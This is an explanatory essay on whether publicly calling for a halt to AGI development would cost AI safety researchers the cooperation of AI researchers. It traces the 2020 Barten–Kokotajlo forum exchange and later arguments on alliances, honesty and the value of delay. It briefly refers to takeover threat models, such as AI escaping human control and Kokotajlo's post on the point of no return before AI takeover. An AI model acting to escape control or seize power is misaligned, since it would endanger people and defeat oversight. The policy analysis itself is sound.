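# Would Calling for a Postponement of AGI Turn AI Researchers Against AI Safety?

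## The question and the 2020 exchange that raised it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it. Some people who follow this work closely fear that such a system could escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. A number of them want governments to halt AGI development until someone can show that it is safe. Others share the fear but think asking for a halt would be a mistake, because they expect it to turn the people who build AI against the people who try to make it safe, and safety to suffer as a result. Two men set out both positions in a 2020 exchange on an internet forum, before the question had drawn much public attention.

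### Two communities with the same employers

The AI research community consists of the people who study or build AI systems in universities, companies and open-source projects, whatever they think of the risks. Much of their work is capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. The AI safety community consists of people who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some do technical research, for example on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Others work on policy.

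The safety community is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on forums where many in the community write, puts it at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These figures are rough. In the comments, the author conceded that he may have counted too many people at some policy organisations, and a commenter objected that he had included Google DeepMind but left out the safety and governance teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

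That objection also shows how far the two communities overlap. The companies racing to build more powerful systems employ many of the people who worry about them, and fund capabilities and safety research from the same budget, though very unequally. In the Bloomberg opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight, and likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside spending on capability.

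People also move between the two groups. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two men in the 2020 exchange, left a philosophy doctorate for AI Impacts and then the Center on Long-Term Risk, two research groups that study the long-run effects of AI. According to his forum profile, he then joined OpenAI and quit after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. A career like his makes it hard to treat the groups as separate camps. It also explains why the goodwill of AI researchers matters so much to safety researchers, who often need access to a company's models to do their work and need its engineers to adopt the results.

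### What a halt would and would not be

In this debate, postponement means halting AGI development until its risks fall below a stated level. Unlike a permanent ban, it has a condition for ending, though the difference could be slight in practice, since nobody knows when or whether that condition could be met. Specific proposals, usually called "pauses" or "moratoriums", vary widely. *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose title refers to the probability of catastrophe, calls for a global and indefinite stop. One of its conditions for lifting the stop is a consensus on safety among nearly all experts. Sharpe, in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, proposes pausing work on the most advanced general systems and moving the investment into "tool AI" and defensive technology, so much AI research would continue.

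A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, including measures well short of a halt. Ordinary regulation, by contrast, sets conditions on how people may do something but leaves them free to do it. One commenter in the 2020 discussion argued that governments find it much easier to regulate how and where an activity happens than whether it happens, and suggested strict guidelines for AGI research, with monitoring and ethics rules like those for nuclear or medical research. An AI researcher may welcome safety testing and still resent a proposal to stop her work, so a survey that finds support for "regulation" is weak evidence of how the same people would react to a call for a halt.

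The term AGI also causes some confusion. Otto Barten, the other man in the exchange, used it interchangeably with "superintelligence" and "the Singularity" in the 2019 post *Looking for non-AI people to work on AGI risks*. He had in mind a system that might quickly become orders of magnitude smarter than people. Someone who takes AGI to mean a very capable office assistant will think a request to postpone it is a much larger and stranger demand than the one Barten was making.

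### How the exchange began

In that 2019 post, Barten described himself as a 33-year-old physicist, engineer, climate activist and startup founder who had concluded that AGI was more likely than climate change to wipe out humanity. He was looking for other "non-AI people" to work with. He wrote that many safety researchers and futurists found the idea of stopping AGI development novel, while many people outside the field thought it very sensible, at least if all else failed.

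The argument with Kokotajlo started the following year, in the comments under Kokotajlo's post *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and the dangers of AI. The post argued that people who want to reduce AI risk should plan around the point at which they lose the ability to do so, which might come years before any AI is in control. In one of its scenarios, AI earns so much money that opposition to slowing it down becomes too strong, and the people who worried wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

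Barten asked whether anyone was building such a movement. Kokotajlo said that this was not his area of expertise, but that it was very easy to do more harm than good by starting political movements, and he thought it better for the issue to stay out of the mainstream for as long as possible. He argued that once a question becomes political, two one-sided programmes fight over it and careful solutions are lost. He preferred think-tank work and lobbying, and saw a need for a public movement only where there was already massive organised opposition to overcome.

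Barten argued in the thread that either researchers find a technical and ethical solution in time, or somebody has to delay AGI until they do. He doubted that the solution would arrive in time, and he believed that AI academics and AI companies were both strongly opposed to delay. He thought only a force at least as powerful as the two together could impose a delay, and the only such force he could think of was a popular movement. He was not much troubled by partisanship, because if one of two parties came to take the danger seriously, there would be a fair chance of meaningful action about half of the time, which was better than none. He also remarked that many people on the forum had backgrounds in AI academia or AI companies, which had reasons to keep going.

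The two men agreed to talk. On 18 November 2020, the date in the forum's list of his posts, Barten published the result.

### The post and its five counterarguments

Barten (2020), in *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, proposed applying the precautionary principle to AGI. Under this principle, people should hold off on an activity that might do grave and irreversible harm until they have good reason to think it safe, even if the science is unsettled. He saw two ways to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which were to solve alignment or to postpone AGI until it was solved. Since nobody could be sure that alignment could be solved, or solved in time, he wanted to pursue both. Companies and academics had no incentive to restrain themselves, so he looked to states, ideally acting through a global treaty, or otherwise through one among the countries most likely to build AGI.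 In the comments he suggested that a public body of knowledgeable people without ties to AI research should estimate the risk, on the model of the Dutch environmental planning agency. He mentioned 1 per cent as a possible threshold above which an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or something comparably final, would be too high.

Kokotajlo disagreed, mostly for three reasons. Barten listed these first, then added two more from the comments and elsewhere.

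1. Calling for postponement would alienate the AI community from the AI safety community and so hurt the chances of achieving safe AI.
2. Influencing governments is hard, and influencing them in the right direction is harder still, so useful regulation would be difficult or even impossible to obtain.
3. If computer hardware and other AI research keep advancing while AGI research stands still, the eventual jump to AGI will be faster, and a faster jump is probably more dangerous.
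4. Only so many people work on reducing existential risk, and their time achieves more in safety research than in campaigning for delay.
5. A delay that binds only the most safety-minded developers leaves the lead to the others.

Four of these counterarguments can be set aside. They concern whether a halt is attainable, whether it would reduce the danger, and whether it is the best use of scarce effort, and they would be just as strong if every AI researcher favoured the idea. The first, the alienation objection, differs because it concerns the harm that asking for a halt could do. Campaigners could do all of that harm without ever obtaining a law. If the second counterargument is right and useful regulation is nearly out of reach, the first becomes more serious, because the safety community would lose its allies and gain nothing.

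The comments suggest that this was the main disagreement among safety researchers. One of them, whom Barten addressed as Adam, thought that every safety researcher in some sense favored halting AGI research, and that the open question was whether anyone could do it without causing too much damage. He agreed with Kokotajlo on that. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, expected a campaign to fail and to make AI researchers see the safety community as enemies. Barten wrote that he felt lonely because everyone he had met either did not fear AGI or trusted in a technical solution and opposed regulation.

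### Barten's two answers

Barten first replied that a group outside AGI safety could call for postponement, and that safety research, being in principle unrelated, would not suffer. Such a group could even campaign against existential risks in general, which would distance it further from safety research. This decoupling proposal is meant to confine any resentment to the separate group. Barten co-founded such a group, the Existential Risk Observatory, in 2021. One commenter saw a double bind, because campaigners who keep their distance from safety researchers also lose their advice.

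In his second answer, Barten conceded that there might be a small adverse effect, but he thought a larger benefit would outweigh it, because the prospect of regulation would push companies and universities to put more money into safety. The earlier thread shows this mechanism most clearly. If a developer may not build AGI until it has shown that the risk is acceptably low, safety research is the only way to get there, so a company that wants to build AGI has a commercial reason to fund it. The benefit depends on how seriously companies take the threat of regulation. A campaign that nobody expects to succeed would give them little reason to spend anything, and AI researchers might still resent it.

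According to Barten, Kokotajlo said that this could change his mind if it were really true, and that research into "respondents' behaviour", for example, could establish it. This condition is loose, because we have it second-hand, Kokotajlo said only that his mind "could" change, and the account doesn't specify who the respondents would be or what they would be responding to. The condition most naturally refers to the second answer, that the gain in safety funding would exceed the loss in goodwill. Settling that would require measuring both. A survey of AI researchers would mainly help measure the loss, while the gain depends on how companies and universities spend their money when they expect regulation.

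The post contains no evidence on either. Barten and Kokotajlo both took it for granted that AI researchers would dislike a halt, and neither cited a survey of them. Kokotajlo treated their hostility as a reason to keep quiet. For Barten it was a reason to look for support elsewhere. Their disagreement therefore breaks down into questions that evidence can address, at least in part:

- **Do AI researchers oppose a halt?** If a large share of them favour one, or would under conditions they find reasonable, a call for it has far fewer people to alienate than either man supposed.
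- **Do those who oppose it punish safety researchers for it?** Disagreeing with a proposal is cheap and common. The objection needs something more, such as refusing to collaborate, turning down safety papers or ignoring safety advice.
- **Can they tell the groups apart?** Decoupling works only if the spillover is small, spillover being the share of resentment at a pause campaign that lands on safety researchers who took no part in it. It is also possible that a radical group makes moderates look more reasonable. Students of protest movements call the change that a radical wing causes in support for the moderate wing, for better or worse, the radical flank effect.
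- **Does it matter who asks?** Barten wanted outsiders to make the call. The same request might meet a different reception if it came from scientists who build the systems themselves.

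## The case that a call to postpone AGI would cost safety researchers their allies

People who raise the alienation objection usually do so in a sentence or two, as Kokotajlo did with Barten. Written out in full, it makes four predictions, each with its own assumptions:

1. AI researchers take a call for postponement as a threat to their own work. This assumes that most of them do not want a halt, and that even those whose work is far from AGI think the callers have them in mind.
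2. They blame the AI safety community. This assumes that the callers belong to that community, or that researchers do not much care whether they do.
3. They withdraw what safety work needs from them, such as funding, access to models, their own labour and a hearing for its results. This assumes that resentment changes what people do, and that the people who resent the call control these things.
4. The loss to safety exceeds any gain from delay. This assumes that the call has little chance of producing a delay, or that a delay would be worth little.

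Each prediction depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives each of the first three a 70 per cent chance, supposing the earlier ones come true, should see about a one-in-three chance that safety researchers lose something (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). But how much they lose depends on how hostile AI researchers become and, to a great extent, on which ones do. If only a tenth turned hostile, but that tenth ran the largest companies, safety research could suffer badly. A one-in-three chance of that may be too much to risk for a law that few people expect to pass.

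### Why researchers would feel threatened

One of the bluntest versions of the objection comes from an online discussion about why so few people who worried about AI proposed slowing it down. The discussion was among effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways of doing good. One participant expected that any proposal to slow AI would antagonise most AI researchers and do little to slow it, and preferred to build alliances with them so that more of their research would take safety into account.

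Another participant said that researchers' views of AI safety ranged from thinking it stupid but harmless to thinking it very important while still wanting to continue AI research. If researchers learned that safety advocates wanted to slow their work, the participant predicted, the dismissive ones would start to care because someone was trying to stop them, and the sympathetic ones would withdraw their support. The participant added that AI researchers had far more power than safety advocates, and compared publicly proposing a slowdown to calling for the overthrow of a totalitarian regime while living under it.

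The participant pointed out that anyone who expected a call for postponement to cost safety researchers their allies would keep quiet. So safety researchers' silence about postponement is poor evidence that they opposed it.

A third participant disliked the comparison, partly because some AI researchers come from families that fled the Soviet Union, and offered a different explanation for the likely hostility. In this participant's view, AI researchers are scientists and engineers, not tyrants. They know what benefits their work could bring and have watched badly informed campaigns against vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified crops, so they could easily mistake a careful argument about AGI for another such campaign.

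Whether campaigners can reduce the hostility depends on which account is right. If researchers are defending their livelihoods, a better argument will not help much. If they are reacting to what looks like technophobia, campaigners can avoid some of the hostility by getting the technical facts right and admitting the downsides of a halt.

Critics had already accused safety advocates of technophobia. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, answered criticism from the think tank ITIF in *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites*. It denied that the movement for beneficial AI aimed to slow research down, and said the goal was to ensure that research could continue. In 2023, the institute published the best-known call for a pause.

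Researchers who have no intention of building AGI could also feel threatened by a call to postpone it. In the comments on *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?*, Steven Byrnes argued that nobody knows which line of research will lead to AGI, so he could not see how to stop AGI research without also stopping AI research in general and some neuroscience. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) describes an "intellectualist" faction that wants to develop AI for intellectual reasons. A halt would take away the work these people value, and a well-paid job on some other product would not replace it. A narrower proposal, such as Sharpe's pause on only the most advanced general systems, should threaten fewer researchers, provided they notice how limited it is.

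One anecdote fits the prediction about blame. The co-founder of an AI start-up complained on a forum that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor". He offered this as slight evidence that many effective altruists now treated slowing AI as part of their identity. Another user replied that the remark was unreasonable and that the person who made it did not speak for the movement. The co-founder had judged a community by one member's conduct, but a single case cannot show how often people do this.

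### What safety researchers stand to lose

The fullest statement of the objection is Scott Alexander's essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2022. He compares AI to an imaginary "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell work on fossil fuel capabilities, Greenpeace works on fossil fuel safety, and everyone goes to the same parties. Readers often asked him why people who feared AI did not act more like environmentalists, for instance by being cooler towards friends who took jobs in capabilities research or by campaigning for burdensome regulation.

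His answer is partly historical. Shane Legg, who wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligence, co-founded DeepMind. OpenAI's founders spoke publicly about the danger of human-level AI. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to start Anthropic, and most of the $580 million it raised came from people who shared their concerns. A hostile campaign would therefore attack companies that safety advocates had created and funded.

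Alexander then lists what the safety community gets from the arrangement:

- Safety teams inside the companies. He thinks that they do good work and that the companies fund them well.
- Access to the newest models, which the companies give to those teams.
- Recruits. Most AI researchers outside the safety field are students, academics or contributors to open-source projects, and in 2022 he judged them neutral to positive about safety. After a campaign against AI research, they might see safety advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a faction out to destroy their way of life.
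- Cooperation on shared policies. He knew of a team trying to get the companies to agree on how to publish potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. Companies might also help to draft regulation.

He also mentions that Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's co-founders, sometimes said he might slow the company down as it approached superintelligence. If Hassabis meant it, friendly relations with the companies could help delay AGI, and a campaign that soured those relations could result in less delay than no campaign at all.

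Company leaders decide on safety teams, model access and shared policies, while thousands of individuals decide whether to go into safety research. A chief executive irritated by a pause campaign might close a safety team, although a company that finds its team useful has little reason to disband it because outsiders have called for a halt. Alexander's case therefore seems strongest for recruits, whose choices depend on reputation, and for voluntary agreements, which a company can easily abandon. Olson's comparison of safety investment to a rounding error also suggests that the teams were worth less than Alexander implies.

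The goodwill was also recent. Five years earlier, Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) described the conference as partly the field's public debut. A talk on ending the taboo around AI safety was especially well received, and the speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had hidden his interest in the subject because he feared his professor's reaction. People who remembered such stories had reason to think the field could lose its new respectability.

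Alexander sees the choice as keeping an alliance or betraying it, and finds the argument for betrayal "pretty slim". Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, rejects the moral overtones of that framing, but she also reports that the worry about losing allies was widespread. She cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, as someone else who worried that spreading fear about AI would alienate the leading labs.

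#### Shared beliefs as well as shared employers

Jeffrey Heninger thought that Alexander had missed a reason for the closeness. In AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, he argues that safety and capabilities researchers share the unusual belief that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for building it. They disagree mainly about how hard AGI will be to align. Outsiders disagree about all of it, including whether humanity should have long-term goals.

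Heninger tests the comparison by sorting environmentalists by their views on energy. Some want less economic activity and do not accept that society should have abundant energy. Others want abundant energy from sources such as solar, nuclear or fusion. A third group accepts that fossil fuels will remain important and works on cleaner coal, safer pipelines and carbon capture. He thinks it would be fair to count this third group as part of the fossil fuel community, and that AI safety researchers resemble this group.

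If he is right, AI researchers could see a call for postponement as desertion by people who had seemed to want the same future. Barten's version still allows that future, because the halt ends once AGI is safe. But a researcher who expects that condition never to be met may see the halt as permanent.

Heninger was not defending the alliance. He wanted more people to work towards long-term progress without accepting that AGI is inevitable, and he observed that safety work often advances capabilities and that safety researchers regularly join or found capabilities companies. On his account, some of the cooperation Alexander fears losing was bringing AGI closer. Ending the alliance would therefore do less harm, though how much less is hard to say.

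#### The need for capable models

Alignment researchers need access to models because much of their work consists of trying a technique on a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. One critic of a pause argued, when GPT-4 was the benchmark, that a halt would interrupt this process by limiting researchers to systems they could already align fairly well. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the critic noted, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments, and in the critic's view achieved very little. They made progress once they had large language models to work on, for example with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind they prefer.

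This argument against a halt doesn't by itself show that asking for one would do harm, but a failed campaign could cause the same problem. If the companies kept building and, out of resentment, stopped sharing their newest systems with safety researchers, outside alignment researchers would be stuck with older models, as they would be under a halt, while capabilities research continued as before. The harm would depend on how far publicly available models lag behind the best ones, and researchers employed by the companies might not be affected at all.

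An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity during the debate over pausing AI, described another way the alliance could end. He too wanted AI development to go more slowly, but he feared that campaigning would change who joined the safety community, and that the newcomers would oppose the most productive research, much as some environmentalists oppose carbon capture because it might make people feel better without solving the real problem. One commenter partly bore out this fear by arguing that inadequate safety work at the companies helps them market their products as safe. If views like that spread, safety advocates might end the cooperation themselves. The employee disclosed where he worked after a reader asked him to, and the request was fair, because many of the people who best understand the alliance's value also earn their living from it.

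### Why delay might not make up for the loss

The participant who defended AI researchers against the comparison with tyrants also offered a calculation. Nobody knows for certain that slowing AI reduces the overall risk. Faster progress would shorten the time during which humanity is exposed to other dangers, and there would be less computing hardware in the world when powerful AI arrived, which might make the transition less disruptive. Suppose, then, that the odds are 60:40 that slowing down helps, and that it does as much good if it helps as harm if it does not. Calling that amount 1, the expected benefit is

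0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2,

or a fifth of what it would be if slowing down were sure to help. Most of the good that slowing might do cancels against the harm.

The calculation also depends on the relative size of the two fields. AI research is larger than safety research by orders of magnitude, and research has diminishing returns because people make the easy discoveries first. Raising a budget from $1 million to $10 million therefore matters much more than raising one from $10,001 million to $10,010 million. If a given effort has a hundred times more effect in the smaller field, and the uncertainty about slowing down multiplies that advantage by five, working on safety is 500 times better. The participant's own estimate was "at least hundreds of times", and they concluded that nobody should put safety work at risk for the sake of a slowdown.

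Another participant doubted the comparison. The same effort might either increase safety research tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million, or cut general AI research by 1 per cent, from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. In absolute terms, the cut is more than ten times as large as the increase, and the participants did not settle whether absolute amounts or proportions matter more.

The result is also sensitive to its inputs. At odds of 90:10, the expected benefit rises from 0.2 to 0.8. It also rises to 0.8 at 60:40 if the benefit when slowing down helps is twice the harm when it doesn't. And the calculation assumes that people slow progress in small steps, such as by persuading one researcher at a time to change fields. A campaign for a law has a small chance of affecting the entire field at once, so dividing effort by the size of the field is a poor way to estimate its value. The calculation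 is a reason to be modest about the value of delay, but I would not rest the objection on the factor of several hundred.

Alexander also expects little benefit from a campaign for a separate reason: shame works only on people who can feel it. In his view, the companies most open to arguments about safety in 2022 were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders gave in to a campaign, or their employees grumbled and quit, the lead would pass to companies just behind them that cared less, such as Facebook. He asks whether we would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to reach it in 2044. Barten's list of counterarguments included a delay that binds only the most safety-minded developers, and on Alexander's account a campaign could cause such a delay even without winning a law.

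He admits that he made the dates up. He says that if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the thirty extra years might transform alignment research enough to protect even a careless developer. He also doesn't oppose every slowdown, and would accept rules that let only a few large companies work on AGI, slowly and carefully, although such rules go against his libertarian instincts. He objects to a hostile campaign against the companies, which is narrower than Barten's proposal that states should act.

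National laws raise the same problem between countries. Shulman, in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, argues that if the United States slowed down without an international agreement strong enough to last, it would narrow its lead and leave less slack for alignment when it matters most. He thought the 2023 pause letter was global only in name, because in practice it applied at the time to the leading American lab and would not have stopped Chinese developers from catching up. Others in the exchange suggested that a rival might relax and pause too, which Shulman thought possible but less likely. His argument does not apply to a halt that binds every major developer, which Barten wanted and many pause campaigners ask for.

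A reader of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay critical of attempts to slow AI, objected that most people who want to buy time want it for technical progress in alignment, which tends to accumulate, rather than for building institutions. If so, the benefit of delay depends on the same researchers whom a campaign might deprive of recruits and access to models. Ten extra years with a badly weakened safety field could help less than five with a healthy one. The same reader doubted that even a century would be enough to solve the open problems, in which case neither the delay nor the alliance is likely to save anyone.

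### Winning researchers over first

In the same comment, Byrnes wrote that even if a treaty against AGI were the right goal, he thought advocates would first have to get AI researchers, and scientists generally, to think about AGI and gradually to care about the danger. A campaign for a treaty would have no chance until then. He added, half joking, that once advocates had done this they might not need the treaty.

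He also gave a practical reason: even if a treaty passed, many AI researchers would think the rule stupid and could move to a country that had not signed. So researchers' goodwill affects whether a halt would work, apart from any effect it has on safety research.

Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, makes a similar argument in an academic journal. He distinguishes extrinsic measures, such as regulations, which outsiders impose on AI developers, from intrinsic measures, which make developers want to build beneficial AI. According to a summary by his institute, GCRI, developers' reactions to extrinsic measures can determine whether those measures succeed. A rule that people accept needs little enforcement. The intrinsic measures he considers include social norms within the field, messengers whom researchers already respect, and messages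 framed to make beneficial AI appealing to them. He also includes stigma against AI that is not beneficial, so he leaves some room for the disapproval that worried Alexander. Baum writes about beneficial design in general, and he drew on examples from fields such as environmental protection because there was little earlier research on AI. His paper supports the view that researchers' reactions matter, but it doesn't show how they would react to a call for a halt.

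Byrnes's advice is weakest where it suggests that persuasion could make a law unnecessary. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic needed little persuading that AI was dangerous, and they built it anyway. Shulman's explanation is that even developers who believe the risk is large may go ahead for private gain, or because they dislike what a rival would do with the technology. He says OpenAI was founded and funded in significant part because Elon Musk feared what Google's leaders would do. Researchers convinced of the danger would still need a rule that bound their competitors, although they would be much more likely to welcome one.

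Byrnes's argument is therefore an argument for waiting, which is risky if AGI is close. Campaigning too early may make enemies of people who would later have been persuaded, but if campaigners wait too long, AI may become too profitable for anyone to oppose, as in Kokotajlo's own scenario. Byrnes did not say how many researchers would have to be convinced before it was safe to call for a postponement.

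## The case that the call is worth making despite the risk to relations

Some people accept that a call for postponement would anger AI researchers but think safety researchers should make it anyway. They may believe that the anger would be unjustified, or that silence also does damage. But they have to show that the possible delay is worth more than the safety work that the call might prevent.

### Betrayal and punishment

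Alexander's language of alliance and betrayal has a counterpart in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting (letting the other down), whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. People who worry about AI often call campaigning against capabilities research "defection", but Grace thinks that is the wrong word.

She argues that AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and that many of them agree AI might do so, which means that people who push for caution share their goal. She also denies that researchers have a moral right to endanger everyone else, so demanding that they be more careful takes away nothing they were entitled to. She asks why "cooperation" should require safety researchers to hide what they want while capabilities researchers contribute by building dangerous systems. The arrangement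 may reflect who has more power, but then she would not call it cooperation.

Grace concedes that the people who control AI development might react badly. She would describe this as "we might get punished", a prediction, rather than "we shouldn't defect", a moral judgement. If anything here should be condemned as defection, she says, it is building machines that could plausibly destroy the world, or standing by while others do. She admits that the matter would be more complicated if the builders were confident that their work was safe and she merely disagreed. But in the survey she cites, the median AI researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5 to 10 per cent.

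Grace's point about shared goals is less persuasive for a halt than for caution in general. A researcher can put the risk at 5 per cent and still think the benefits justify it, or think the danger comes from somebody else's project. Undeserved punishment can still do damage. A chief executive would be wrong to close a safety team out of spite, but the team would be gone all the same. Grace's argument should matter to people who kept quiet out of loyalty to friends in the industry. But it doesn't establish how likely the punishment is or how much harm it would do, so it doesn't refute the alienation objection as a prediction.

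Grace also suggests that talk of betrayal may be partly self-fulfilling. If a man described seeing his friends as cheating on his partner, the partner could reasonably feel hurt, even though there is nothing wrong with seeing friends. Similarly, AI researchers who hear safety researchers describe a slowdown as a betrayal may take any call for one as a hostile act. If she is right, the safety community could avoid some of the resentment by changing how it talks about slowing down.

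### Whether keeping quiet is honest

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published an essay called *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed moratoriums with safety researchers, investors, politicians and others, and reported that too many of these people privately wanted AGI progress to stop but thought this infeasible. In public, these people asked for something milder because they feared that an extreme position would make others less willing to listen to them about the measures they could get. They avoided outright falsehoods and saw their milder public position as a tactic.

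Leahy and Gabe call it lying, because it predictably leads others to believe something false. They also object that, in practice, it makes a halt harder to ask for. When they argued for one, people told them they were a minority even within the safety community, most of whom saw an acceptable way to keep building AGI.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, in which a company commits to stronger safety measures as its models become more capable. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, presented its version as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. According to Leahy and Gabe, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the idea to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position. Some people felt constrained by the Overton window, the range of policies the public considers acceptable. Leahy and Gabe replied that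 these people helped to set the window by staying silent.

The accusation is more convincing in some cases than in others. One commenter pointed to a US Senate hearing in May 2023, where a senator reminded Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that he had once said superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator then asked about jobs, and Altman answered that question. Another witness, Gary Marcus, observed that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. When asked again, Altman said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". The commenter considered this a lie of omission. A legislator who heard only that answer would have had little idea that Altman had ever talked about extinction.

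Most safety researchers who support modest rules are in a different position. Another commenter compared them to someone who would like a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This is honest unless the campaigner hides the preference for $20. A researcher can likewise believe that a wiser society would stop AGI development and that scaling policies are the best thing to promote in ours. A commenter with experience in animal advocacy added that social movements would have achieved nothing without compromising and working with people's existing views.

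A fourth commenter asked whether most people at those companies and funding bodies believed that all AGI progress should stop. If they don't, they aren't concealing a belief by staying silent, and a norm that treats silence as suspicious would lead to accusations of dishonesty against people who merely disagree. On this question, Leahy and Gabe rely on their private conversations, which readers cannot check.

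In *On lies and liars*, Alfour complained about readers who had told him that lies of omission are not lies. The harm he and Leahy described matters more than whether to call it lying, and some people who disliked their tone also recognised it. In the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice wasn't quite right. She had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but became more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington.

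The tactical case for silence also assumes that people can predict how their statements will change public opinion. *You aren't in charge of the Overton window* questions this. People can observe that the range of acceptable opinion moves without being able to forecast how it will respond if they say less than they believe, because that depends on how a great many other people react to them and to one another. But the same doubt applies to the alienation objection and to Leahy and Gabe's prediction that coordinated candour would delay AGI by much longer than any scaling policy would.

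The honesty argument therefore supports only the claim that safety researchers who want a halt should say so when the subject comes up. They can then go on working for the second-best policy. Leahy and Gabe want more than that, including a joint public statement and organised opposition to the companies that race. AI researchers would probably resent a stated opinion less than an organised campaign.

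### Whether pressure raises spending on safety

Barten claimed that the threat of postponement would push companies and universities to spend more on safety, and that this would outweigh any loss of goodwill. Other industries offer some support. Drug companies pay for clinical trials largely because regulators won't let them sell new medicines otherwise. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues for similar rules for AI in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026). He says companies taking risks with every human life should have to produce safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to build. He wants these to be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and wants development to be illegal until a neutral third party has certified that the system meets clear standards.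 He notes that this is vastly more than AI companies have to do now.

Rules like these would force companies to spend more on showing that their systems were safe. But Barten's claim is about the threat of rules, and a company can respond to that threat by fighting the rules. Meta and OpenAI both wrote letters opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols. A halt would be much stricter than that bill, so the threat of one would give companies more reason to lobby as well as to invest in safety.

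One commenter on *Should we postpone AGI until we reach safety?* expected regulation to take resources away from safety, because people who might have found technical solutions or persuaded others would instead spend their time arguing for rules, enforcing them and complying with them. The commenter also expected restrictions to make the more cautious developers drop out first and to push some research into secrecy, where fewer outsiders would be able to notice that a seemingly innocuous part of a plan was catastrophic.

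A company that has to pass particular tests will spend the extra money on whatever gets it through them, which might be alignment research but might equally be paperwork. University researchers have no product awaiting approval and depend largely on grants, so a threat to postpone AGI would do little for their budgets unless governments or companies funded the safety research that the rules called for.

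The scaling policies partly fit Barten's account. Companies began to adopt them in the months after the pause letter of March 2023, and a "middle ground" between a moratorium and nothing is easier to promote once somebody is demanding a moratorium. But the people who drafted the policies were already worried about AI and might have written them anyway. A better test would compare safety budgets before and after a credible threat of regulation, at companies more and less exposed to it, and would count research separately from compliance and lobbying. Companies seldom publish the figures outsiders would need for this, and Olson had to guess even at the number of people.

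### What a delay might be worth

If regulatory pressure does not make up for the lost goodwill, the case for the call depends on the value of the delay itself. Carlsmith wants a delay because safety research takes time, and if developers don't have enough time between one generation of AI and the next, they may build something that destroys humanity. He writes that people who accept that this could happen and still reject any restraint are in effect planning to die in those scenarios.

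He thinks the political obstacles are serious but that people exaggerate them by treating the race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction if your country builds superintelligence first, a 60 per cent chance if a rival does, and a 10 per cent chance if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have reason to rush too. If the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side wants to do what the other does, so its choice depends largely on what it expects the other to do.

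This gives a public call more influence than it would have in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that shows it is willing to slow down makes it safer for its rival to do the same. Carlsmith, drawing on Grace, adds that the reasoning fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, because that side will rush whatever the other does.

Carlsmith also estimates how much a delay would have to reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. Waiting does harm if safe superintelligence would cure diseases and protect humanity from other disasters. He puts the average person's chance of dying in a given year at about 0.75 per cent, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies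 if what matters is humanity's survival, and the higher if it is the lives of people now alive. He thinks a delay could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

Bostrom (2026) is less favourable to delay. In a working paper that considers only the interests of people already living, he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. On many of his assumptions, it is best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. Carlsmith considers leaving out future generations a glaring moral omission, but he agrees that a pause has drawbacks and that campaigners should not demand near-certainty before lifting one.

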